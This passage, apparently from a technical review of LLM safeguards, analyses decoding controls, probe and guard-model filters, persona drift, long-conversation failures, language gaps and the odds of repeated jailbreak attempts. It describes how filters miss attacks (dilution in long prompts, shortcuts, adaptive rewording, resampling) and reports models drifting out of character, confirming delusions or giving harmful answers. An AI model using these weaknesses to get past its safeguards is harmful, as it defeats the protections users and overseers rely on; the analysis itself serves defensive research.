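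The judge prevents many false alarms. Vicuna already refused 37% of safe XSTest questions, and TrajGuard raised that by 1.5 percentage points. It blocked none of 200 ordinary instructions. Without the judge, false alarms on the harmless test prompts rose by 18.4 points. Liu and colleagues warn that specialised subjects such as medicine or law may need new reference examples, and that an attacker who knows the system could try to keep the activations away from the harmful group.

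### Taking back part of an answer

Stopping an answer doesn't help if the user has already read the dangerous part. TrajGuard usually flagged an answer after 18 to 33 tokens, but it took about 86 on average for DeepInception. A chatbot that displays each word immediately would already have shown the text generated before the flag.

CARE keeps the latest tokens hidden in a buffer, typically of 40 tokens. Every 20 tokens, a guard model reads the user's request and the whole answer so far, including the hidden part. If it finds a problem, the software deletes the buffer and has the model criticise its own answer, starting with "oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This criticism becomes part of the new answer and steers what follows. The software can try this up to five times.

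In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, Hu and colleagues reduced harmful responses to 4.5%, with 56% of answers preferred to GPT-4o's. When they deleted the buffer and let the model try again without criticism, 10.1% of responses were harmful, so the instruction to reflect accounts for most of the reduction. Contrastive decoding, used only after an alarm, left 4.6% of responses harmful and kept answer quality at 50%. These results are strong evidence for intervening selectively, although they come from one model and one dataset.

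The buffer also limits how much text the software can take back. Suppose harmful text begins at token 201, but the guard model doesn't detect it until token 280. With a 40-token buffer, the user has already seen the first 40 harmful tokens. An 80-token buffer would have hidden all the harmful text. Hu and colleagues found that larger buffers reduced the rate of harmful responses to about 1%, but users waited for about 120 tokens on average, and answer quality fell somewhat. With a small buffer, allowing more attempts stopped helping once the rate reached about 4.5%.

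### The same prompt under different sampling settings

After any adjustment to the probabilities, the software still has to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one and remains common, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Beyond Tokens*. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Lowering the temperature setting makes the draw less random by favouring the most likely tokens more strongly.

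The choice of decoding method can hide a failure. In the SafeDecoding example, the model had a 57% chance of refusing the unfamiliar prompt. With greedy decoding, it would refuse every time, so a test would record no failure. With sampling at a temperature of 1, it would start to comply 43% of the time, and a user who sent the prompt three times would have an 81% chance of getting at least one such answer. Xu and colleagues mainly tested greedy decoding and found that attacks succeeded slightly more often when the software sampled from a wider range of tokens.

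Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request varies between refusal, partial help and full compliance. He gave four models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 876 plain harmful requests under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, the number that fixes the random draws. The category varied for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. At a fixed temperature of 1, changing only the seed changed the category for 13% to 24% of requests. With greedy decoding, the category still varied for 5% to 12% of requests, partly because of small differences in hardware calculations and partly because the model grading the responses was inconsistent.

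Many of the unstable requests asked for copyrighted text, which the models seemed to have no clear tendency to either refuse or provide. Higher temperatures also didn't make the models comply more often on average. But on Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the overall verdict from repeated tests only 92.5% of the time, so testing one response per prompt doesn't reliably show which prompts are safe. In another test of the same model, *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) found that 30 of 128 prompts were safe under the default sampling settings but failed under others.

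## Filters that classify prompts and responses

A filter blocks or allows a prompt or an answer, and a developer can retrain or replace it without changing how the model answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes separate filters as now standard around the most capable commercial models. But filters learn from examples, and several recent tests show that they can perform almost perfectly on prompts from familiar sources and badly on prompts from new ones.

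### From a score to a block

A guard model works from text alone, so it has to process the whole conversation again. This can double the computation if the guard is as capable as the model it monitors. A probe instead reuses activations that the main model has already computed. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, probes needed less than a ten-thousandth of the computation required to classify prompts with a language model.

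The simplest probe gives each token j the score

s_j = w·x_j

where x_j is the token's activations at one layer and w is a list of weights. Training adjusts w so that harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. The software combines the token scores into a single score for the prompt, and flags the prompt if that score exceeds a threshold. The developer decides whether a flagged prompt then gets a refusal, an answer from a weaker model or a second check. Many guard models return only a label, which leaves the developer no threshold to adjust.

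Lowering the threshold catches more harmful prompts but also flags more harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues, who built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, chose thresholds that minimised a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions that resemble attacks. In an earlier version, the weight for missed attacks was 1. The table applies the error rates of their preferred design under each weighting to a hypothetical set of one million short prompts, 100 of which are attacks.

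| Weight on missed attacks | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | 83 |
| 5 | 7,000 | 91 |

Catching eight more attacks also produces about 4,900 more false alarms. At the higher weight, the probe wrongly flags only 0.7% of ordinary prompts, but just one flag in 78 is a real attack, so a developer who refused every flagged prompt would mostly be refusing harmless users.

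### Strong on some rules, weak on others

A single accuracy figure can also hide large differences between kinds of harm. In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models and moderation services on more than 100,000 examples from eight fields. They extracted rules from over 150 policy documents, had language models write text that broke each rule, and then had that text rewritten into harmless examples on the same topics. The table gives F1 scores for four of the guard models. A score of 100 would mean no misses and no false alarms.

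| Guard model | Cybersecurity | Finance | Data protection (GDPR) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 88.0 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 47.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 81.6 | 49.6 | 32.7 | 37.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 83.5 | 58.5 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 85.0 | 90.4 | 78.2 | 67.9 |

Llama Guard 4, from Meta, handles cybersecurity well but caught only 3.8% of the violations of EU AI Act rules. Earlier versions did much better on those rules but worse on social media. A company that upgraded its filter without testing the new version on its own rules could lose protection it already had.

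Most of the guard models tended to miss harm rather than raise false alarms. A low score means that a business can't assume a general filter covers its field, but the guard model may still do the job its developer designed it for. The examples are synthetic, and the model may have had no training on some of these rules.

### A short harmful passage in a long prompt

The way a probe combines token scores matters little for a one-line question but a great deal for a prompt that includes a whole codebase. Suppose a harmful passage is 50 tokens long and each of its tokens scores 4, while every other token scores −1. The software flags a prompt if the combined score is above 0. In a prompt of n tokens, the mean score is

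[50 × 4 − (n − 50)] / n = 250/n − 1

so the filter misses the passage as soon as the prompt is longer than 250 tokens.

An attention probe replaces the plain mean with a weighted one and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of any other token, the harmful passage receives most of the total weight in most prompts, but only about 5% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, because harmless tokens can't lower the highest score.

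The maximum has the opposite weakness. If each harmless token has a small chance p of scoring above the threshold by accident, and these accidents are independent, the chance of a false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n

which grows with the length of the prompt. The table uses p = 1 in a million.

| Tokens in prompt | Mean | Attention-weighted mean | Maximum | False alarms on harmless prompts, using the maximum |
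|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 4.00 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −0.75 | 3.91 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −0.98 | 3.17 | 4 | 1% |
| 900,000 | −1.00 | −0.74 | 4 | 59% |

A compromise is to average the scores over a short window, slide the window along the prompt and take the highest average. With a window of ten tokens, a stray score of 4 among nine scores of −1 gives an average of −0.5, which is below the threshold. A window inside the harmful passage still averages 4.

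### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these ways of combining scores on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained their main probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, because training on long prompts takes a lot of compute. The training data included harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, such as requests to explain a famous data breach. They made the long test prompts by surrounding short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

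The MultiMax probe, one of their new designs, uses several scoring directions, called heads, and adds up the highest score for each:

S = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

where y_j is the token's activations after a small neural network has transformed them, and v_h is the direction for head h. The design they preferred takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. The table gives error rates in percent.

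| Test prompts | Kind in training? | Mean | Attention | MultiMax | Preferred design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed attacks** | | | | | |
| Short | Yes | 13.7 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 8.6 |
| Several turns | Yes | 63.3 | 35.9 | 30.5 | 26.3 |
| Long | No | 99.1 | 87.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 70.5 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Automated red teaming | No | 47.6 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| **False alarms** | | | | | |
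| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security chats | Yes | 8.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 11.5 |
| Long coding prompts | No | 0.5 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 1.2 |

Automated red teaming here means that another model rewrote the requests to make them harder to detect. No prompt appeared in both training and testing, and even the kinds of prompts used in both differed somewhat. For example, the ordinary short prompts in the test were all about coding.

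On long prompts, the results closely match the arithmetic. The mean probe missed almost every attack, and the attention probe missed most of them. MultiMax missed almost none but flagged nearly 8% of harmless long prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%. The windowed design kept most of MultiMax's improvement in detection, with far fewer false alarms. Poor training may explain some of the mean probe's other failures, since the researchers found that their setup suited larger probes better than simple linear ones.

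Training on long prompts also cut the share of long attacks that the attention probe missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, with false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts. But it made training 22 times more expensive, because the activations for such long prompts don't fit in the processors' memory. The better design achieved nearly the same result when trained only on short prompts, which is useful for a developer who wants to retrain a filter often.

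Language models used as filters can also fail on long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the long attacks, and the smaller Flash Lite missed 55%. Flash had the lowest weighted error of any single filter, at 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the preferred probe. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data, but the uncertainty remains wide. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and tests programs, found another probe after about 2,500 attempts, and the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish it from their preferred design.

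### Consulting a language model on uncertain prompts

The production system of Cunningham and colleagues is a cascade, which puts a cheap filter before an expensive one. Kramár and colleagues tested a version with two thresholds. The software allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. When the preferred probe consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts, the weighted error was lower than for either filter alone. (An appendix to the study puts the share at about 3%.)

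This arrangement is attractive, but the evidence for the exact gain is weak because the error bars overlap and the researchers chose the best thresholds by trying them on the test data. The share of prompts that need a second check also depends on the mix of prompts. If a new product brings in many prompts with middling scores, more prompts will need that check and costs will rise, even if the thresholds stay the same.

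A cascade also can't correct the probe's confident errors. In the invented example, the mean score of a 900,000-token prompt with a harmful passage rounds to −1.00, the same as for a harmless prompt. The software would allow both without running the language model, unless a separate detector marked the long prompt as unfamiliar. Without such a detector, the language model can catch an unfamiliar attack only if the probe gives it at least a middling score.

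Of the prompt shifts Kramár and colleagues tested, their methods handled long prompts best. Their preferred probe missed a quarter of attacks spread over several turns, even though it was trained on some. The training set held only 41 such attacks, compared with 1,928 short ones, so more examples might help. The probe also missed 42.5% of the automated red-teaming prompts. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They studied only cybersecurity and only filters that check the user's input.

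Google has since put probes based on these findings into the public versions of Gemini. In a system that already has other safeguards, a filter that takes little compute can be worth having even if a determined attacker can get past it.

### Leaving out a whole source of prompts

Developers often test a filter on prompts held back from each dataset. These prompts are new to the filter, but they come from the same sources as the training prompts. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, which is stricter, developers train the filter on every dataset except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset.

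*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared the two methods on 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The harmful prompts included dangerous requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents, while the harmless ones ranged from general questions to business emails. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a filter gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

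A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in the ordinary test, but 0.912 when its training data excluded the test dataset. The ordinary test therefore overstated the probe's performance on a new source by 0.084. Across four models from three families, this gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

The averages again cover wide variation between datasets. Accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7% on one dataset of mixed prompts, but from 94.5% to 69.1% on another. On a collection of harmless emails from the energy company Enron, false alarms rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. Changing the monitored model could matter even more. On one dataset of attacks against AI agents, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of prompts, while a probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

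Some of the drop in AUC may come from the way Fomin calculated it. Fomin trained a separate probe for each left-out dataset, then pooled all the probes' scores to compute the overall AUC. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. A real filter has a similar problem, though, because its developer has to choose one threshold before seeing the new prompts.

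Training on fewer sources leads to much larger losses in accuracy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) trained each probe on one collection of harmless prompts and one of harmful prompts, using seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but the paper reports that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new collections.

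Those losses were mostly on harmful prompts, with drops of 56 to 99 points on new harmful prompts and 4 to 21 points on new harmless ones. In the worst case, a probe on Gemma 3 27B detected none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a standard test collection.

These results are compatible with Fomin's much smaller gap. Fomin trained each probe on 16 datasets and measured AUC, which depends only on how the probe ranks prompts, while Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold. A probe that scores every new harmful prompt just below the threshold catches none of them, but its AUC could still be high if harmless prompts score even lower. A developer could fix such a probe by moving the threshold, but only after collecting labelled examples from the new source.

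### Guard models on newly written prompts

Commercial guard models have far more training data than these probes, but they can also do badly on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the published prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost only 6.5 percentage points.

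Part of each drop comes from a higher share of harmful prompts, which made up about 62% of the published set and 93% of the new one. A guard model that misses many harmful prompts but rarely flags harmless ones will therefore score worse on the new set, even if its accuracy on each kind hasn't changed. The last column estimates this effect from each model's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts.

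| Guard model | Published prompts | New prompts | Drop in points | Drop expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 24 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5 |

The mix of prompts explains almost none of Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy but nearly all of Llama Guard's. Llama Guard was already missing 78% of harmful prompts overall. Granite Guardian's small drop is not a strong reason to use it either, because its accuracy started near 50%. It also answered the request instead of labeling it in 11% of its responses.

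The new prompts are a small sample, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and Young wrote them to be difficult, so they don't show how often Qwen3Guard fails in ordinary use. But a fall of 57 points is too large for sampling error to explain, and choosing a guard model from published scores alone would be unwise. The score may have fallen because Qwen3Guard's training data included some of the published prompts, but Young couldn't confirm this, and the new prompts may just be harder.

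### Shortcuts in the training data

A more general explanation is that filters learn shortcuts, which are features that separate harmful from harmless examples in the training data but have little to do with harm. If the harmful examples are mostly blunt questions and the harmless ones mostly polite instructions, a filter can score well by detecting bluntness. It will then miss harmful requests that are polite and flag harmless ones that are blunt.

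To look for such shortcuts, Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It nearly matched the probes on familiar sources, usually with more than 95% accuracy, so high accuracy there doesn't require any deeper information about harm.

The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the prompt's structure, so that a question about making a bomb became "How to make a bread". The probes wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. This is strong evidence that the probes relied on phrasing, because the prompts were harmless before and after the rephrasing.

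Individual words could also cause false alarms. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest questions, such as how to kill a Python process. The harmless cybersecurity questions in the Gemini training data should help to prevent this, since they use the vocabulary of attacks. In the test, the preferred Gemini probe still flagged 6.7% of such questions, about ten times its rate on ordinary prompts. Some of these errors may reflect real ambiguity about what a user intends.

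The evidence for shortcuts is less complete in Fomin's larger collection. A classifier using the model's activations could identify a prompt's dataset with 89% accuracy. Six of the datasets contained only harmful prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset often reveals whether a prompt is harmful. But the gap was also large for most of the datasets that contained both. Fomin identified 14 features that seemed to work as shortcuts, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Other features may carry the same information, but Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

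Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap, including giving some training examples more weight and removing the directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. Removing those directions made the results worse overall, possibly because the directions also contain information about harm. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset but fell by 34 on another.

### Training on written policies

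Another approach is to train a guard model to apply whatever rules it receives, so that it depends less on one fixed idea of harm. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2026) built guard models that check text against a policy written by the user. For example, a pharmacy could supply its own rules about doses without retraining the model. The models also detected traditional kinds of harm more accurately than guard models with fixed categories.

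Some evidence suggests that this skill transfers. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes a guard model that checks whether an AI agent's actions on websites comply with written policies. The researchers divided the tasks into five domains and left out one at a time. Accuracy was about 93% on the domains used in training and averaged 90.8% on the one left out. This drop is much smaller than in the tests of probes, but all five domains came from the same benchmark. Fomin warns that leaving out a dataset understates the problem when the remaining datasets were built in a similar way.

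In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies from one benchmark to the training data of a small guard model raised its score on that benchmark's test from 64.78 to 70.26, but its scores on two other benchmarks improved only slightly. Policies seem to help most when the new rules and text format resemble those in training. A developer would still need examples in the formats the filter will process, such as chats, documents and records of an agent's actions.

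### Asking the model to classify before reading the probe

Probes can improve without any new training prompts. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction asking the model to begin its reply by labelling the input malicious or benign. The software read the model's activations at the end of the instruction and then removed the instruction, so the answer to the user didn't change. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the user's message.

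The tests covered three models and 13 datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time. Detection on the unseen dataset improved in 22 of 27 cases, and the average gain was up to about 4 AUC points, depending on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC for HarmBench rose from 81 to 91 on a 100-point scale. The gain on Qwen 3.5 9B was small, probably in part because its probe already did well. The instruction also helped probes that combine scores over many tokens, including mean, attention and MultiMax designs.

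Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as naming the real categories, malicious and benign, so the request to classify seems to matter more than the categories. On Gemma 4 12B, the instruction brought the activations for harmful prompts from different datasets closer to a common direction, which would explain why a probe trained on some datasets worked better on another. But naming the real categories helped when the threshold allowed only 1% false alarms, a setting closer to how a company would run a filter.

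Some of the benefit comes from adding any text after the message. In 73% of comparisons, the instructions to classify did better than a neutral instruction to read the message carefully, but the typical gain was smaller. David and Fomin don't claim to have closed the gap between familiar and new datasets.

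## Whether real and hostile prompts land where controls fail

Steering vectors, system prompts, decoding controls and filters all fail more often on some kinds of prompt than on others. How much harm this causes depends on who sends those prompts. Ordinary users send them by accident, so the risk depends on how common they are in ordinary traffic. Attackers search for them, and their success depends on how many attempts they get and how much they learn from each one.

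### Conversations that move a model out of character

Activation capping keeps a model close to its usual character as a helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues, who introduced it, also studied which conversations move a model away from that character when nobody is attempting a jailbreak. They had three large models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2) play users who talked to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The simulated users wanted coding help, writing help, emotional support or a philosophical discussion about AI. Each pair of models had 100 conversations of each kind, of up to 15 turns. The tested models had no system prompt.

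In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted only slightly from the assistant end of the axis. They moved much further away in emotional conversations and discussions of their own nature. This happened with all three models, whichever model played the user.

Lu and colleagues then tried to predict a model's position on the axis from the user's latest message alone. They converted about 15,000 messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and fitted a regression. It explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next answer, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on how far the model has already drifted. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept models in character, while emotional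 disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved them out of it.

If so, a practical question can bring a model back to its normal range. In one example, Qwen started by playing a criminal and answering unethical questions. After several requests for ordinary explanations, it returned to that range and refused the next harmful question about half the time. But people in distress rarely switch to practical questions, and each message also reflects the conversation before it. Some of the regression's accuracy may also come from recognising the topic.

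Drift is not harmful in itself. The correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 between a model's position and its later harmful answers come from a separate experiment, in which Lu and colleagues assigned the model a role, asked it an unrelated question and then a harmful one. Position therefore explains about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The role also matters. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

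Simulated users can show which topics put a model at risk, but not how often real people raise them. They also stay on an assigned topic throughout the experiment, whereas a real person might close the app, call a friend or become more distressed because of an answer. Lu and colleagues checked that the transcripts looked natural but recommend repeating the experiment with human users.

### Long conversations with real users

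A study with real users found that a model can stray from its instructions within minutes. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 80 people aged 65 or over talk to a voice assistant built on GPT-4o. Each person had up to six sessions over three days, averaging six minutes each. Each session had a set protocol. In a mental health check-in, for example, the assistant was supposed to ask about mood and anxiety without giving advice.

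The assistant departed from the protocol in 455 of its 4,338 turns (10.5%), and the researchers call these departures drift. The rate ranged from 2.0% in sessions about the person's past to 24.4% in sessions about physical health. In five of the six session types, drift was less common early on and peaked later, mostly between 60% and 80% of the way through. In the physical health sessions, it rose from 3% of turns in the first tenth of the session to a peak of 38%.

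These figures are rough. A language model assigned the labels, and when people checked 12 sessions, it had found only 15 of the 30 turns they counted as drift. It flagged no turns wrongly in those sessions, so the true rate could be considerably higher. The researchers did not test the timing pattern statistically. Later parts of a session also involve different tasks, such as making a plan, which may explain the pattern better than session length does. Above all, drift in this study meant unrequested advice or a skipped step, and was seldom dangerous. Viranda and colleagues did not evaluate the assistant's safety filters.

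OpenAI described a similar pattern in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). It said that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less serious than it was. These admissions carry weight because the company sees more real conversations than any outside researcher, but it gave no failure rates.

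Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the company's latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. In May 2026, OpenAI described a further safeguard in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern.

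In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, the May 2026 updates raised the rate of safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. For risks spread over several conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. These results are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

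Outside researchers have measured the effect of conversation length directly. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 589 excerpts from the chat histories of 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to chatbots, then scored the replies. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models' rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 more earlier messages in the conversation.

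A longer history might make replies worse only because it contains more bad answers for the model to imitate. When Moore and colleagues adjusted for this, 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of replies that discouraged harm by about 4 points. The effects on flattery and on helping with harm were too small to distinguish from zero.

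Moore and colleagues chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so none of these rates apply to ordinary chats. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, had a lower rate of delusional behaviour on a second attempt, at 50.3% compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. Across models, the rate ranged from 11.2% for GPT-5.4 mini to about 70% for the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20. The tests left out ChatGPT's system prompt and memory, so they don't show whether OpenAI's newer safeguards work.

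Very long conversations are unusual even among people who have had such experiences. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which analysed the logs behind *DelusionEval*, found a median length of 14 messages. The average was about 82, so a small number of very long conversations must contain a large share of the messages.

### How often ordinary users reach the weak spots

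The best estimate of how common such failures are comes from *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026). They used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. The table combines their findings with OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT.

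| Measure | Service | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | Claude.ai | 0.076% |
| Conversations showing severe user vulnerability | Claude.ai | about 0.3% |
| Weekly users showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Weekly users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT | 0.07% |
| Messages showing signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | ChatGPT | 0.05% |

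Only the first row counts failures. The other rows show how often people are in situations where a failure would be especially dangerous, whether or not the chatbot responds well. OpenAI warns that these situations are so rare that small changes in measurement can substantially alter the estimates. Still, Sharma and colleagues cite 800 million weekly ChatGPT users for 2025, and 0.15% of that would be 1.2 million people a week.

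The failures also vary by topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the traffic. Lu and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern with simulated users, where coding conversations were stable but emotional ones were not. The agreement is more convincing because the two studies used different models and measured different things.

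"Potential" is a judgement about the conversation, not a finding that anyone was harmed. Sharma and colleagues found evidence that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. They regard this as a lower bound, since someone who acts on bad advice may never return to mention it. User ratings would not reveal the problem, because users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more positively than average.

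### Prompts in other languages

Users' prompts often vary in language, and the effect on safeguards depends heavily on the model. Public bodies from several countries, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK, jointly tested Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Large in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, with results within about 10–15% of the English ones. They were weaker than in English for Mandarin and Japanese as well as for languages with less training text, such as Kiswahili.

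In Malay, Cantonese and several other languages, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave partial instructions for something harmful. A decoding control that makes only the opening words safe would miss these instructions. The results are only indicative, since the institutes ran most tests only once and translation quality varied.

A larger study found that models are not always safest in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses to harmful prompts in ten languages. Of the 61 configurations they tested (combinations of a model and its sampling settings), 22 were least safe in English. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts but only 12.3% of Bengali ones. GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

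The 22 configurations include 16 versions of Grok and four of DeepSeek, so they represent far fewer than 22 separate models. But the pattern also appeared on a second set of prompts in 22 of 53 configurations, this time including more GPT models. Comprehension failures occurred in only about 2% of the Grok responses checked, so they don't explain the pattern. A developer therefore can't estimate safety in Bengali by subtracting a fixed amount from the English score.

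These two studies mostly test what models learned in training. Guard models have their own training data, which adds a separate source of error. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a guard model can score well in English and much worse in other languages if its training never covered them. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) found that guard models scored highest in English on a test built for African languages. By contrast, the guard model in *IndicGuard* (2026), trained for English and ten Indian languages, had an F1 score of 0.891 on English prompts and averaged only 0.012 lower in the other languages. Missing training data therefore seems to be a larger problem than the languages themselves, at least for languages that a developer has chosen to cover.

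Comparisons between whole languages don't show how a control handles regional dialects or typing errors, which are common in real messages. A misspelling might cause errors in a filter but not in the model behind it, or the reverse. To test this, developers would need to change the spelling or dialect of a prompt while keeping its meaning the same.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

For an attacker, one success can be enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

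1 − (1 − p)^n

At one failure in 1,000, this gives 63% after 1,000 attempts.

| Failure rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 | Attempts for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 6,931 |

If a control fails one-tenth as often, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to get past it. This helps a lot against someone typing prompts by hand, but less against someone with a program that sends thousands of them.

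Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose that 1% of the possible wordings of a harmful request succeed 10% of the time and the rest never succeed. Averaged over all wordings, the control fails 1 time in 1,000. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of success, because that wording probably never works. An attacker who picks a new wording at random each time has a 63% chance. After finding a wording that works, the attacker needs about ten more attempts with it, on average, to succeed again.

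Attackers can also learn from refusals and adjust their next attempt, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. The formula can therefore overestimate the success of someone who repeats one prompt and underestimate that of someone who adapts, as Anthropic's automated attacker does with its 400 calls. At a constant failure rate of 1 in 1,000, 400 independent attempts would have only a 33% chance of at least one success, so 400 attempts without a success would not rule out that rate.

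How much an attacker gains by repeating a prompt depends on how much the model's answers vary, as they did in Larsen's tests of sampling settings. Zhang and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt under each configuration and found that, in languages with little training text, answers to the same prompt varied more between safe and unsafe. Repeating a prompt may therefore help an attacker more in those languages, even where the average failure rate is lower than in English.

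The formula also needs a failure rate for the prompts that attackers send. The three models Lu and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to 0.5% to 4.5% of plain harmful questions, but to 65% to 89% of jailbreaks that try to change the model's character. An attacker with such a prompt would need only one or two attempts. Protection against jailbreaks was also the weakest of the five areas in the joint test by public bodies.

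### Account limits and layers of control

Companies can limit attempts by closing the accounts of people who seem to be attacking a system. Suppose that each attempt has a probability p of succeeding and a separate probability b of getting the account closed. The chance that an attacker succeeds before losing the account is

p / (p + b)

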